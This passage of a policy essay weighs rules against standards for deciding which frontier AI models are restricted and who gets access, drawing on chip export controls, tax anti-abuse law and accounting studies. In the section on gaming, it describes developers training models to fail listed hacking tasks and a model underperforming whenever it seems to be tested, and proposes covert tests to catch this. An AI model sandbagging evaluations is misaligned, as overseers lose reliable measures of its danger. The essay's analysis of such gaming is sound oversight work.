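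Ball considered delay expensive because a developer earns back much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, a two-week delay takes up about 12% of it. The loss would be smaller if every competitor had to wait as long, because the period would then start and end two weeks later. It would be larger if competitors could keep selling, as OpenAI could with its existing models while Fable 5 was unavailable.

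Unclear requirements may also have made safeguards stricter. After the June ban, Anthropic trained a classifier that stopped the technique Amazon had found but flagged more harmless coding requests. This resembles choosing level 4 in the example. But Anthropic may have been right to accept more false alarms, and nobody outside the company can tell without knowing how much misuse the classifier prevented.

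Smaller developers complained that they knew less about the framework than large ones did. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that only a handful of companies were present when officials explained it in August. Companies that work with open models, which appeared to be exempt, did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily or what would happen if they did. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have the government's approval.

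Nolan notes that the exemption might instead help these companies, because they would face fewer obstacles while catching up. The complaints show that developers were confused in August, but no one had yet reported a customer switching because of it. The companies in the room also lacked complete information, since the framework left its main terms undefined.

### When a clear rule doesn't help

The June ban is the best evidence that a clear rule can leave people no better prepared. Its text was precise, but Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

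A rule helps people plan only if they hear of it in time and can find out the facts it depends on. Anthropic could predict exactly how officials would treat a French customer, but it couldn't tell which customers were French. A rule against admitting anyone convicted of computer crime would cause similar trouble in a country that doesn't let companies see criminal records. Anthropic also learned of the ban on the evening it took effect. If Commerce had announced it a month ahead, Anthropic might have had time to check passports and keep access open for some Americans.

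Frequent changes can also make a precise rule hard to plan around. Suppose a model takes nine months to build and the government rewrites its hacking threshold every three months. A developer that starts work in January has to guess the threshold that will be in force in October, three versions later. The government could promise to judge each model by the threshold in force when its training began, though it might then have to approve a model that it had since learned was dangerous.

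Muchmore (2016) argues in *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design* that large swings between certainty and uncertainty are probably worse than a steady, moderate level of uncertainty. For example, a company that builds its product on Fable 5 would probably cope better if it knew the model might be unavailable on some days than if the model seemed permanent and vanished overnight. Muchmore also warns that calls for legal certainty rarely affect everyone equally. A large security vendor that asks for "clear rules" may want access to depend on an accreditation that it already holds and its smaller rivals do not.

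Exceptions can also make a rule less predictable. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) gives the example of a 65-mile-per-hour speed limit from which judges sometimes excuse drivers. The limit is still a rule if judges rarely do this, perhaps for someone rushing a sick friend to the hospital, but it becomes more like a standard if they do it often and unpredictably. OpenAI's written exclusion of individuals from Daybreak Red is precise apart from the phrase "as an exception." How well a lone researcher can predict the decision depends on how many exceptions OpenAI makes, and it has not published that number.

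Changes and exceptions do less damage if people hear about them early. Anthropic has announced that the login requirements for Defense Access will become stricter on December 15, so applicants have time to prepare. The five maintainers can plan for a rule change on a known date much more easily than for a reviewer's changing opinion of small teams.

### Learning from published decisions

Published decisions can turn parts of a standard into rules, but only if later decision-makers rely on them. Korobkin's example is a law that requires landlords to provide "habitable" apartments. Suppose four courts in a row decide that an apartment without heat is uninhabitable, each considering the question afresh. A landlord can see a pattern, but the fifth court could still disagree. If the second court instead relies on the first court's decision and treats the lack of heat as enough by itself, the landlord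 has a rule about heating, but not yet about leaks or insects.

Publishing past access decisions helps applicants, but a commitment to follow those decisions would help them more. Suppose Anthropic disclosed that it had admitted 180 of 200 small firms with a testing accreditation. The next such firm could estimate its chances at about 90%, give or take 4 percentage points, if reviewers kept deciding as before, but it would not know why Anthropic had refused the other 20. If Anthropic also gave its reasons and promised to treat like cases alike, the firm could object to a refusal that contradicted an earlier decision.

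How easily people can predict the outcome under a standard also depends on what they need to know to apply it. Korobkin contrasts a manufacturer that may dump waste wherever this is "reasonable" with one that must follow the ordinary practice of its industry. The first manufacturer has to study health risks, the neighborhood and the alternatives. The second only has to know what its competitors do, which may take less effort than learning a complicated rule.

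A standard such as "Protect accounts as well as a careful security firm would" could be quite predictable, since firms know which protections are common. Decisions are harder to predict under a standard such as "Admit applicants whose defensive benefit outweighs the risk of misuse." A list of factors would help mainly with easy cases, unless it also gave their weights.

Published decisions would help less with coverage. Thousands of people apply for access, but developers finish only a few frontier models each year, and each new model may differ from the last in the abilities that worry officials. The episodes of June 2026 gave other developers little guidance. Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic's models without publishing what a passing evaluation would look like.

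Ball proposes that independent auditors first check whether developers follow their own published safety plans. After a few years, the auditors could become familiar enough with good practice to agree on shared standards. Until then, a developer could tell from its own plan what the auditors would check, but it wouldn't know whether officials would accept the plan unless the government agreed to be bound by the auditors' findings.

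Early answers could help developers predict whether a model will be covered more than past decisions could. Under the executive order, developers can ask whether a model still in development would be covered. A developer that got a reliable answer six months before launch would not need a bright-line threshold to plan its release. But officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready, and the order has no provision binding the government to an early answer if the finished model is more capable than expected.

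## Which form is easier to game

Suppose a rule restricts access to any model that completes at least 70 of 100 hacking tasks, and officials tell a developer six months before launch that its model, which completes 75, will be covered. The developer can accept the restriction or try to escape it. It could make the model worse at hacking, so that it completes only 69 tasks, which is what the rule is for. Or it could game the rule by teaching the model to fail six of the listed tasks while leaving it able to do others like them. Gaming means changing the fact a decision depends on without changing the danger behind it.

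People can game access decisions by shaping the product to fall below a line, shaping the applicant to look eligible, or influencing whoever decides. Rules mostly encourage the first two methods because they give people a fixed target. A standard leaves more to the decision-maker's judgment, so people gain more by influencing that person.

### Chips designed around a threshold

The US government has already faced this problem with computer chips. On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a license if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score is the number of trillions of operations the chip performs per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 needed a license because it performed 312 trillion operations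 per second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 4,992, and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

About a month later Nvidia had a chip for Chinese customers, the A800, that calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia later slowed its newer H100 in a similar way and sold it in China as the H800. The rule applied only to chips that met its conditions for both processing power and communication speed, so Nvidia could keep the processing power and give up some speed. The H800 was still good enough for DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, to train its V3 model on.

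The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap a year after the original rule. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the revision dropped the communication speed that Nvidia had designed around. Mondaq, which publishes law firms' briefings, gives the new thresholds for the most tightly controlled chips:

- a processing score of at least 4,800, or
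- a processing score of at least 1,600 and a "performance density" of at least 5.92

Performance density is a chip's score divided by its area in square millimeters. Without a limit on it, a buyer could have replaced one chip scoring 4,800 with three scoring 1,600. Export Compliance Daily reported that officials wanted to stop that kind of substitution. A designer can still keep a chip scoring 1,600 under the density limit by making it larger than about 270 square millimeters, but larger chips cost more to make.

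The Bureau of Industry and Security described the density test as a way to "preempt future workarounds". It also required exporters to notify the government about some chips just below the line, so officials would at least see what companies were building there. According to CSET, the revised rule covered many more chips, including powerful gaming chips, so it became harder to game partly by becoming more over-inclusive.

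Nvidia also found a way to stay under the new rule's limits with its next chip for China, the H20. The chip scored 2,368, and a less strict set of controls began at 2,400. In April 2025 officials told Nvidia that it needed a license for the H20 anyway.

AI developers could try something similar with a hacking test. A model's ability depends partly on its harness, the software that gives it tools, manages its memory and guides its work. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a sophisticated harness can turn even an easily available open model into a powerful hacking tool. If the test covers only the model, a developer can submit a model that scores 65 and separately sell a harness that would raise its score to 80. The drafters could require the laboratory to use the best harness available, but someone would then have to judge which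 harness is best.

### Why patching may never end

The law professor David Weisbach, who helped develop the model of firms with private compliance costs, explained this pattern in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). He argued that if the law taxes a rare transaction too lightly, advisers steer their clients into it until it becomes common. Drafters then need detailed law for transactions that nobody would use except to save tax, and each new clause gives the advisers another boundary to study. Weisbach therefore objected to Kaplow's reasoning, which suggests writing clauses for common cases and leaving the rare ones alone.

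Weisbach's remedy is a broad anti-abuse standard on top of fairly simple rules. It lets officials disregard an arrangement that follows the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose. Standards usually cost a lot to apply, but this one could be cheap if it discourages people from attempting such arrangements. Suppose advisers find one new gap a year and each patch costs $200,000. If a dispute under the anti-abuse standard costs $50,000, the standard is cheaper if there are fewer than four disputes a year, even before counting the tax the government loses while drafting each patch.

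The US Treasury issued a general anti-abuse regulation for partnerships in 1995. In 2010 Congress put the "economic substance" test into statute, which requires a transaction to change the taxpayer's position apart from tax and to have a substantial purpose other than saving tax. Normally only the government can use such tests to recharacterize a transaction. For example, it may treat a company's purchase of its own shares as a disguised dividend, but shareholders who received a dividend usually can't relabel it later as a sale of shares.

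An anti-abuse clause for AI models could work the same way. If a developer trained a model to fail the listed tasks and it scored 68, officials could still restrict it. A developer whose model scored 72 couldn't use the clause to avoid restrictions by arguing that the model was harmless.

The tax version doesn't fully apply here, however. It forbids transactions arranged purely to avoid tax, but a developer that removes dangerous skills purely to get below 70 has done what the government wanted. The clause would have to depend on whether the danger remained, and officials would need other tests to find out.

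An anti-abuse test would also make the rule less certain for honest developers. Choi's *The substantive canons of tax law* describes how courts have traditionally applied such tests by weighing the facts of the case and ignoring the tax statute. Some judges consider the statute anyway, which has produced inconsistent decisions. A developer with an honest 68 could therefore no longer be sure it was free to sell its model.

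### What accountants do with precise rules

Accounting offers some evidence on whether imprecise standards discourage gaming. Under one of the old American tests, a company that leased a machine for at least 75% of its useful life had to record the lease much like a purchase, with the debt on its balance sheet. If the lease covered only 74%, the company could keep the debt off. Under the international standard, the test was whether the lease covered the "major part" of the machine's life.

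Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002), in *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*, asked 253 auditors at one large firm to describe times when they believed a client was trying to manipulate its reported profit. The auditors recalled 515 attempts. Managers tended to restructure transactions to fit a precise standard, but when the standard was imprecise they tended to leave the transaction alone and rely on a favorable judgment. Auditors were less likely to demand a correction when managers had matched their method to the standard in this way.

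Auditors corrected 44% of the attempts. They let 21% stand because the client had shown that it complied, and 17% because they lacked convincing evidence that the client was wrong. Most of the rest were too small to matter. Managers gamed both kinds of standard, in different ways. The study can't show which kind they gamed more often, because it covers only attempts that auditors noticed and remembered, and doesn't count the times managers could have gamed a standard but didn't.

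*Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) reports two experiments in which chief financial officers decided how to classify a lease under either a more precise or a less precise standard. Brattle's *How Principles-Based Accounting Standards Impact Litigation* (2017) puts the number of participants at nearly 100. Officers with the less precise standard were less likely to choose the aggressive treatment, which flattered the company's accounts. They also agreed with each other more, which suggests that precise rules don't always produce more consistent decisions. A strong audit committee, the part of a company's board that oversees its accounts, restrained officers who had the more precise standard.

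This is probably because a company just inside a bright line can easily defend itself, while one that relies on its own judgment has to worry about persuading a regulator. But the effect depends on whether managers are paid for short-term or long-term results. In *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, Hunter, Rose and colleagues gave a lease case to 135 people experienced in preparing accounts, more than half of them chief financial officers. The precise standard again led to more inflated profits than the imprecise one when incentives were short-term, but it led to lower reported profits when they were long-term.

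Other results are mixed too. *The standard-setters' toolkit* examined retail and transport companies in Australia, Canada, the UK and the US, and found that leaving out bright-line tests didn't materially increase the number of leases that companies recorded as purchases. *Principles-based vs. rules-based accounting standards* (Braun, Haynes and colleagues, 2015) looked at interest costs and found that auditors were more willing to accept the client's preferred treatment under the less precise standard.

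The quality of the evidence may also matter, but researchers disagree about how. Hunter and colleagues describe an experiment by Peytcheva in which participants judged whether a picture showed a duck or a rabbit and had a financial incentive to say rabbit. Fewer of them chose rabbit under loose guidelines than under precise rules when the picture was ambiguous, but the type of guideline made no difference when it was clear. Chicago Booth's *A Guide for More Accurate, Transparent Financial Reporting* summarizes a theoretical model that supports the opposite approach, with rules when evidence is weak and principles when it is sufficient. The model may be the better guide for access decisions, because evidence of an applicant's intent is weak and a company that wants access will argue its case much harder than a participant in the experiment would.

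These studies apply best to a developer that has to classify its own model under a law with heavy fines. Like a financial officer, it would have to defend its choice to someone who could punish it later. The size of the fines matters because Schantl and Wagenhofer (2021), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, find that principles give investors more relevant information but are harder to enforce, and are a poor choice if penalties are low. Users who could lose their access have a similar reason to be careful about how they use a model.

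Applicants have much less to fear, because most risk only a refusal, and Anthropic lets them try again after a week. A criminal applying under a false name is unlikely to worry about justifying the application to a regulator.

### Looking eligible

When conditions for access are published, honest and dishonest applicants alike can see what they need to acquire. A safe harbor is especially vulnerable to gaming because meeting its conditions guarantees access. The risk depends on how much the conditions cost to fake. Suppose access is worth $50,000 to a criminal. Requiring a $50 security key won't keep the criminal out, but requiring a record of finding serious flaws in other people's software might, if faking one would cost $100,000. An established security firm already has such a record, but a talented newcomer would have to spend years earning one.

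Some attackers will work for years to earn trust. In 2024 a programmer discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a widely used set of compression tools. Someone using the name Jia Tan had put it there after contributing useful work for more than two years and becoming a maintainer. A rule that gave access to the maintainers of any widely used library would have given it to Jia Tan. A reviewer with full discretion very probably would have done the same, since the project's founder had worked with Jia Tan throughout and noticed nothing.

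An attacker can also buy access from someone whose application has already been approved. Johnson reports that in November 2026, officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. They thought attackers had become faster and more persistent by combining automated tools with cheap open models or "illegal API resellers", who sell access to AI models without permission. The officials didn't say that anyone had resold a restricted model. Much less is publicly known about applicants who use false identities, although the ID checks and live selfies at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that both companies expect them.

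Reselling an account defeats a rule and a standard equally well. The account holder may meet every condition and deserve a reviewer's trust on the day of the decision, but a stranger may be using the account a month later. The useful defenses come after admission and include limits on the number of users, frequent replacement of login credentials, and monitoring for sudden changes in how an account is used. All of these can be bright-line rules except monitoring, which requires someone to judge whether a change is suspicious.

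Criminals also have less reason to cheat an access program if they can get a similar tool elsewhere. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that open models were approaching the hacking abilities of the leading companies' models, and that underground markets were selling models with their safeguards removed. Stricter conditions for the five library maintainers would not stop an attacker who buys a model from those markets.

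### Influencing the decider

Most of the documented lobbying for access was aimed at the companies. For example, organizations spent two months pressing Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Reports on the government's list of trusted partners describe confusion about who could qualify more than campaigns to get particular applicants listed. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reported that the companies' partner lists need explicit government approval, but the White House denied this. If approval is required, lobbying of the government may increase, because applicants would have to persuade both the company and the government.

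Such lobbying can make sense for each firm even though it wastes money overall. Suppose 200 firms compete for 20 places, each worth $1 million. Without lobbying, each firm has a 10% chance. If one firm could raise its chance to 30% by spending $100,000 on lobbyists, its expected gain of $200,000 would justify the spending. But if all 200 firms do this, each is back at 10%, and together they have spent $20 million, the entire value of the places. Firms have less reason to lobby over the wording of a rule, because rivals of the same size would share the benefit.

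Influence can also take access away from somebody else. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that when Amazon had concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models, its government contact was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. According to ICAEW's *The AI cyber wars are hotting up*, Amazon's chief executive reportedly raised the matter with White House officials before the June ban. Amazon sells its own AI models, but it is also a major investor in Anthropic and was a Glasswing partner, so the ban could hurt it too. It may simply have been reporting a danger. Its motive would have mattered less under a published test, because officials could have checked its findings against it.

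Daniel Castro, who runs a think tank funded by companies including Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, warned in *White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation* (2026) that if one company got approval and a competitor didn't, weeks or months of lost market access "could have a huge impact".

Companies therefore also try to influence who decides. Three lobbyists told Politico that their side would accept government testing if it was voluntary and CAISI ran it (*White House's 'lack of organization' has AI lobbyists fretting*, 2026). The White House framework instead spreads the review across various officials, Axios reported. If every official has to agree to a release, this could make lobbying harder for a developer, who has to persuade all of them, but easier for a rival that wants to stop the release and only has to persuade one.

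Companies can also try to influence rules during drafting. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described a plan in May for a working group of technology executives and officials to design the oversight process. A company in such a group could try to get a threshold set just above its next model, so that it would not need to game the rule later.

### Whether secrecy prevents gaming

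A classified threshold makes it harder for developers to design a model that falls just below it. But the companies that the White House briefed on its framework can use what they learned to design their next models, while outsiders have to guess or hire someone who has seen the details. Developers can also narrow down the threshold by asking about one version of a model after another.

Secrecy also makes influence more valuable. A developer that can't show its model scored 68 has to rely on its standing with the officials who know the score. Secret conditions for users would not stop people from buying resold access, because those buyers never apply.

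Hiding only the test questions avoids some of these problems. Suppose the threshold of 70 is public and a model can complete 80% of all hacking tasks. If the 100 test tasks are public too, the developer only has to teach the model to fail 11 of the tasks it can complete to score 69. If an independent laboratory draws 100 tasks at random from a secret pool of 1,000, the developer can't know which tasks the model needs to fail. To be about 95% sure of scoring below 70, it would have to weaken the model enough to fail about 180 more tasks in the pool, which would mean losing a good deal of real ability.

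A developer could still train its model to do badly whenever it seems to be taking a test. The laboratory could check for this by running some of the tasks through ordinary customer accounts without telling the developer which ones.

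## Which form keeps up with new capabilities

A secret pool of 1,000 hacking tasks is hard to train against, but models may still outgrow it. Opponents argue that rules go out of date faster than officials can rewrite them, and so end up restricting models that no longer matter or missing ones that do. Defenders reply that drafters can build updates into a rule, and that an official's judgment can also go out of date.

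In the break-even example, a rule must be used on 4,000 applications to pay for itself. If 10,000 arrive each year, the rule has to stay valid for about five months.

Most rules get worse gradually. Suppose a rule saves $2,000 per application at first, but the cost of its errors grows by $250 per application each month as AI changes. After eight months it saves nothing. Rewriting it often costs a lot in drafting, while rewriting it rarely lets the errors build up. The total is lowest when the average monthly costs of drafting and errors are equal, which happens if officials rewrite the rule every *T* months:

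***T* = √(2*D* ÷ (*m* × *g*))**

*D* is the cost of each rewrite, *m* the number of applications a month and *g* the monthly growth in error costs per application. With a $2 million rewrite and 10,000 applications a year, *T* is about 4.4 months. If officials only have to change one number, which costs $200,000, *T* falls to about six weeks. A rule for a fast-changing field should therefore be cheap to amend, although applicants have to keep up with every change.

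Some clauses go out of date much faster than others. A requirement to use a security key might last for years. Anthropic accepts recent credit for discovering a software flaw as evidence for Red Team Access, but that credit may become a weaker sign of a firm's skill as AI models make flaws easier to find. Coverage rules probably go out of date fastest, because they depend on measuring the capabilities that are changing.

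### Compute thresholds

The best-known rules for deciding which models are covered use compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

Both numbers are proxies for capability. Toner and Fist, who summarized a series of expert workshops in 2023, wrote that compute is fairly easy to define and verify, and that for a given type of model it correlates strongly with capability. A high threshold also exempts small developers, who can't afford such large training runs. But Toner and Fist warned that new methods might need less compute, and that developers might find creative ways to count it. They compared this to splitting a bank transaction of more than $10,000 into smaller ones to avoid a report.

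Early forecasts suggested that fixed thresholds would cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to either cope with many models or keep raising the threshold.

In 2026 it became clear that the higher threshold also failed to cover some capable models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ operations to train. Anthropic clarified that this includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on LessWrong. A commenter there pointed out that Kaplan's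 "most" means Mythos and Fable may have used more, so it is unclear whether the threshold would have covered the models that worried officials in June.

Anthropic has recommended a lower training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Co-founder Sam McCandlish expects this threshold to cover more Claude models, and perhaps to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

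The lower threshold would not last long either. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations at the start of 2026 would take less than 10²⁶ within five months and less than 10²⁵ in about 20 months. The tenfold lower threshold would therefore last about 15 months longer.

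Raising a compute threshold exempts more of the ordinary models that developers now train with a lot of compute, but it also misses more of the dangerous ones that need less. Lowering it does the reverse. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) therefore recommends using compute only to pick out models for closer scrutiny, and updating the threshold and adding other measures over time. Including a harmless model then does less harm, because an unnecessary test burdens a developer less than an unnecessary restriction. But officials still won't test a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

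The price of using AI is also falling. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Roodman and Bye of Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 13 each year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about 0.04 cents a question.

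These prices are for running a model, so they don't show how quickly the compute needed for training falls, but they affect who can afford an attack. If hacking followed the same trend, an operation that needed $1 million of AI use one year would need about $77,000 the next and $6,000 the year after. That is a big assumption, because the five benchmarks in Roodman's full report, *The plunging price of thought* (2026), cover mathematics, science and games of skill, not hacking. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found prices falling 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only 3.2-fold on another.

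### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule applied a compute threshold directly to access. On January 13, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security created an export category, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers.

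Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) explains that the control required exporters to get a license to send the weights to any country, with exceptions for secure facilities run by American and allied companies. Officials would presume approval of license applications for 18 allies and refusal for other countries. The law firm expected the bureau to raise the threshold over time.

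Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. Commerce called the policies behind the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive", according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. GAO decided a year later that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

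The original rule was still law in the meantime. The law firm Pillsbury advised companies to keep checking their transactions against it, because the government has five years to bring a case. A company that exported weights in June 2025 therefore had some reason to worry until June 2030, although it could argue that it had relied on the government's announcement.

The Commerce Department formally withdrew the rule in November 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the withdrawal removed ECCN 4E091. The category had been in the regulations for 22 months, and officials had never enforced it.

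This episode is weak evidence that rules can't keep up with technology. A new administration abandoned the rule because it disliked the policy, before anyone could see how well the threshold worked. Enforcing the rule wouldn't have settled the dispute over Fable 5 either, because 4E091 controlled the weights and Anthropic's customers receive only answers. But the rule wasn't repealed until 18 months after officials had disowned it, and an outdated threshold could have stayed in place just as long.

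The legal formalities need not take long. The November rule took effect three days after the bureau filed it for public inspection, with 60 days for comments afterwards. It also now requires exporters to get a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides companies based in China or certain other countries with computing power above a total processing score of 12 million. That equals about 2,400 of Nvidia's A100 chips. As training becomes more efficient, those companies will be able to build better models with the same computing power, so this threshold will become outdated just as the 10²⁶ threshold will.

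### When a score stops being useful

Officials could test what a model can do instead of relying on compute, but tests also become outdated. Ho and colleagues observe that most AI benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning that the best models all score near the maximum. *My picture of the present in AI* reports that an older test by the evaluation group METR, which measured the length of task a model can complete half the time, is mostly saturated.

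Test saturation weakens a single cut-off less than a tiered system. If a model that completes 70 of 100 hacking tasks is dangerous enough to restrict, a cut-off at 70 also correctly restricts one that completes 99. But if the program also has a stricter tier for much stronger models, officials can't use the saturated test to decide which models belong in that tier.

Officials could introduce harder tasks without accidentally making the rule stricter. Ho and colleagues' method places models and benchmarks on a common scale, even when different models have taken different tests. Suppose models that score 65, 70 and 75 on the old test score 30, 36 and 42 on the new one. Officials could then replace the old cut-off of 70 with 36. They would still have to decide whether the same ability is as dangerous as before, because defenders may have fixed the flaws that made it dangerous.

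A fixed update schedule can also be too slow. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with a 90% acceleration in April 2024. A regulator who had relied on the earlier rate and expected the best model to reach a certain score in 24 months would have seen it happen in under 13.

Some measures don't reflect capabilities that developers add later in training. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Kaplan sees advantages in this measure but notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly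 in hacking ability.

Even the result of a test on the finished model can become outdated if someone builds a better harness. Suppose a model scores 65 in March, below the cut-off of 70, and its developer sells it to everyone. In June another company publishes a harness that raises the score to 80. A rule could require a new test every three months with the best public harness, or lower the cut-off to 55 to allow for later improvements. Frequent tests are expensive, and the lower cut-off would restrict some models that never improve that much.

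A standard would let officials restrict the model as soon as they learned of the harness. But they would have to notice it first, and they might be reluctant to take a tool away from thousands of paying customers. A rule that requires a new test would at least make them examine the model again.

### Lines that move

Drafters can also define coverage relative to other models. Toner and Fist distinguished models at the cutting edge, a group that changes as the field advances, from models above a fixed level of risk. They favored the first definition because they mainly wanted the government to learn what new models could do.

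The White House framework combines the two ideas by requiring both "state-of-the-art" capabilities and a national security risk. Sources told Axios that many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside it. A relative test suits a program of early reviews because it directs officials' attention to the newest models. But the arrival of better models is a poor reason to lift an access restriction on an older one, because a model that could break into a hospital's network in March can still do so in September.

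A revenue cut-off is easier to apply. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires only large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Revenue indicates which companies can afford these duties, and it remains as easy to check when training methods improve. But it is a poor measure of a model's danger, and as training gets cheaper, more small companies may build dangerous models without reaching the cut-off.

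Limits on development spending have a similar weakness. In an older forecast, the think tank CNAS expected the cost of training a model to any given capability to fall about 1,000-fold in five years. At that pace, if a model costs $100 million to train, the amount in the AI Kill Switch Act, an equally capable one could cost $100,000 five years later.

An automatic formula could lower a compute threshold every year without a new decision. If the law divided 10²⁶ by six each year to match the efficiency gains estimated by Ho and colleagues, the threshold would be about 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years. But if efficiency improved only threefold a year, that threshold would be a quarter of what it should be.

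Scheduled reviews let officials correct such errors. If officials do nothing, a line that is due for review stays in force, while one with an expiry date lapses. That lapse could leave dangerous models unrestricted until Congress or an agency agreed on a new line. The law could instead require officials to assess new models individually once the line expires, which would give them a temporary standard while they wrote the next rule.

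### Fast changes and stable rules

Discretion let officials act quickly in June 2026. Commerce restricted Fable 5 three days after its release and lifted the ban 18 days later, whereas repealing the AI Diffusion Rule took 18 months. If the Amazon report had revealed a serious new danger, a government that had to amend a regulation first might have acted too late. Commerce also lifted the ban after a real change, since Anthropic had trained a new classifier.

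The same speed gave customers a reason not to depend on the model. US export law, as quoted in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), requires rules to be "transparent, predictable, and timely" and to have "the flexibility to be adapted". The bureau tried to provide both predictability and flexibility by giving companies four months to prepare. Four months might be reasonable for a new paperwork requirement, but it is a long time to leave a dangerous model available.

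The conflict is mainly about tightening restrictions. Relaxing a restriction quickly rarely harms customers, so a law could let officials do that at once but require notice before they tighten one, except in an emergency.

Officials with discretion can also be slow to change their minds, and so apply a standard whose wording is still up to date using outdated knowledge. A reviewer who learned in June that writing exploits was a rare and alarming skill in a model might still refuse applicants for that reason in December, when several freely available models could do it.

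### When open models catch up

Refusing attackers a closed model achieves much less once they can download an open one that is just as good. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, has described the capabilities of closed models as good indicators of what open ones may later do. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip lagged the frontier by a year or less. In August 2026, Dahlkamp and colleagues reported that open models still trailed the top American ones.

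A restriction may therefore give defenders about a year, or less if attackers can afford bigger computers. How useful that year is depends on who gets access. Suppose a restricted model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used libraries, and each team with access can repair five a month. Ten teams would repair 600 in a year, leaving 400 for attackers to find with an open model. Twenty teams could repair all 1,000 in ten months. If the five library maintainers wait four months for a decision, they lose a third of the year.

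The AI Diffusion Rule exempted open weights and closed models less powerful than the best open one, so a strong open release could end some restrictions without a new decision. But this meant a foreign developer could end an American restriction by publishing a model's weights. The comparison also has to measure danger well. If officials compared models by compute, an inefficient open model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations could lift the restrictions on a much more dangerous closed one trained with 2 × 10²⁶.

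The table compares other ways to end a restriction, using an invented example. Officials restrict a closed model that completes 75 of 100 hacking tasks. The best open model completes 60 at that time and improves by 1.25 tasks a month, so it reaches 75 after 12 months. The best closed model improves by two tasks a month.

| Form | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|
| Rule: at least 70 tasks | When officials change the rule |
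| Same rule, expiring after 18 months | Month 18, six months after the open model catches up |
| Rule: within 15 tasks of the best model | Month 8, four months before the open model catches up |
| Rule: at least 70 tasks and better than the best open model | Month 12 |
| Incremental-risk standard | When officials decide that the model adds too little, possibly before month 12 |
| Capability-based standard | Not while the model keeps the dangerous capability |

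The incremental-risk standard fits the purpose best in principle, because officials could also consider whether the open model performs as well in real attacks as in tests. But fear of blame may make officials slow to lift a restriction, just as it discourages reviewers from making exceptions. A deadline could help. Once an open model matches the closed model's score, officials could have a fixed period, such as 30 days, to lift the restriction or explain what risk the closed model still adds.

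Keeping the restriction might even reduce oversight, because a security firm that can't get access to the closed model may download the open one, whose use no developer can monitor.

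## Whether decisions can be audited and officials held to account

A duty to lift a restriction or explain it does little good if nobody can check the explanation. An access decision is auditable if a second person can tell from the record whether it followed the stated test. If a rule requires 10,000 dependent projects and the five maintainers' library has 9,000, an auditor can confirm in a minute that the refusal followed the rule, even if the rule is foolish. To hold officials to account, somebody must also have the power to reverse the decision or discipline the person who made it.

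### What the record has to contain

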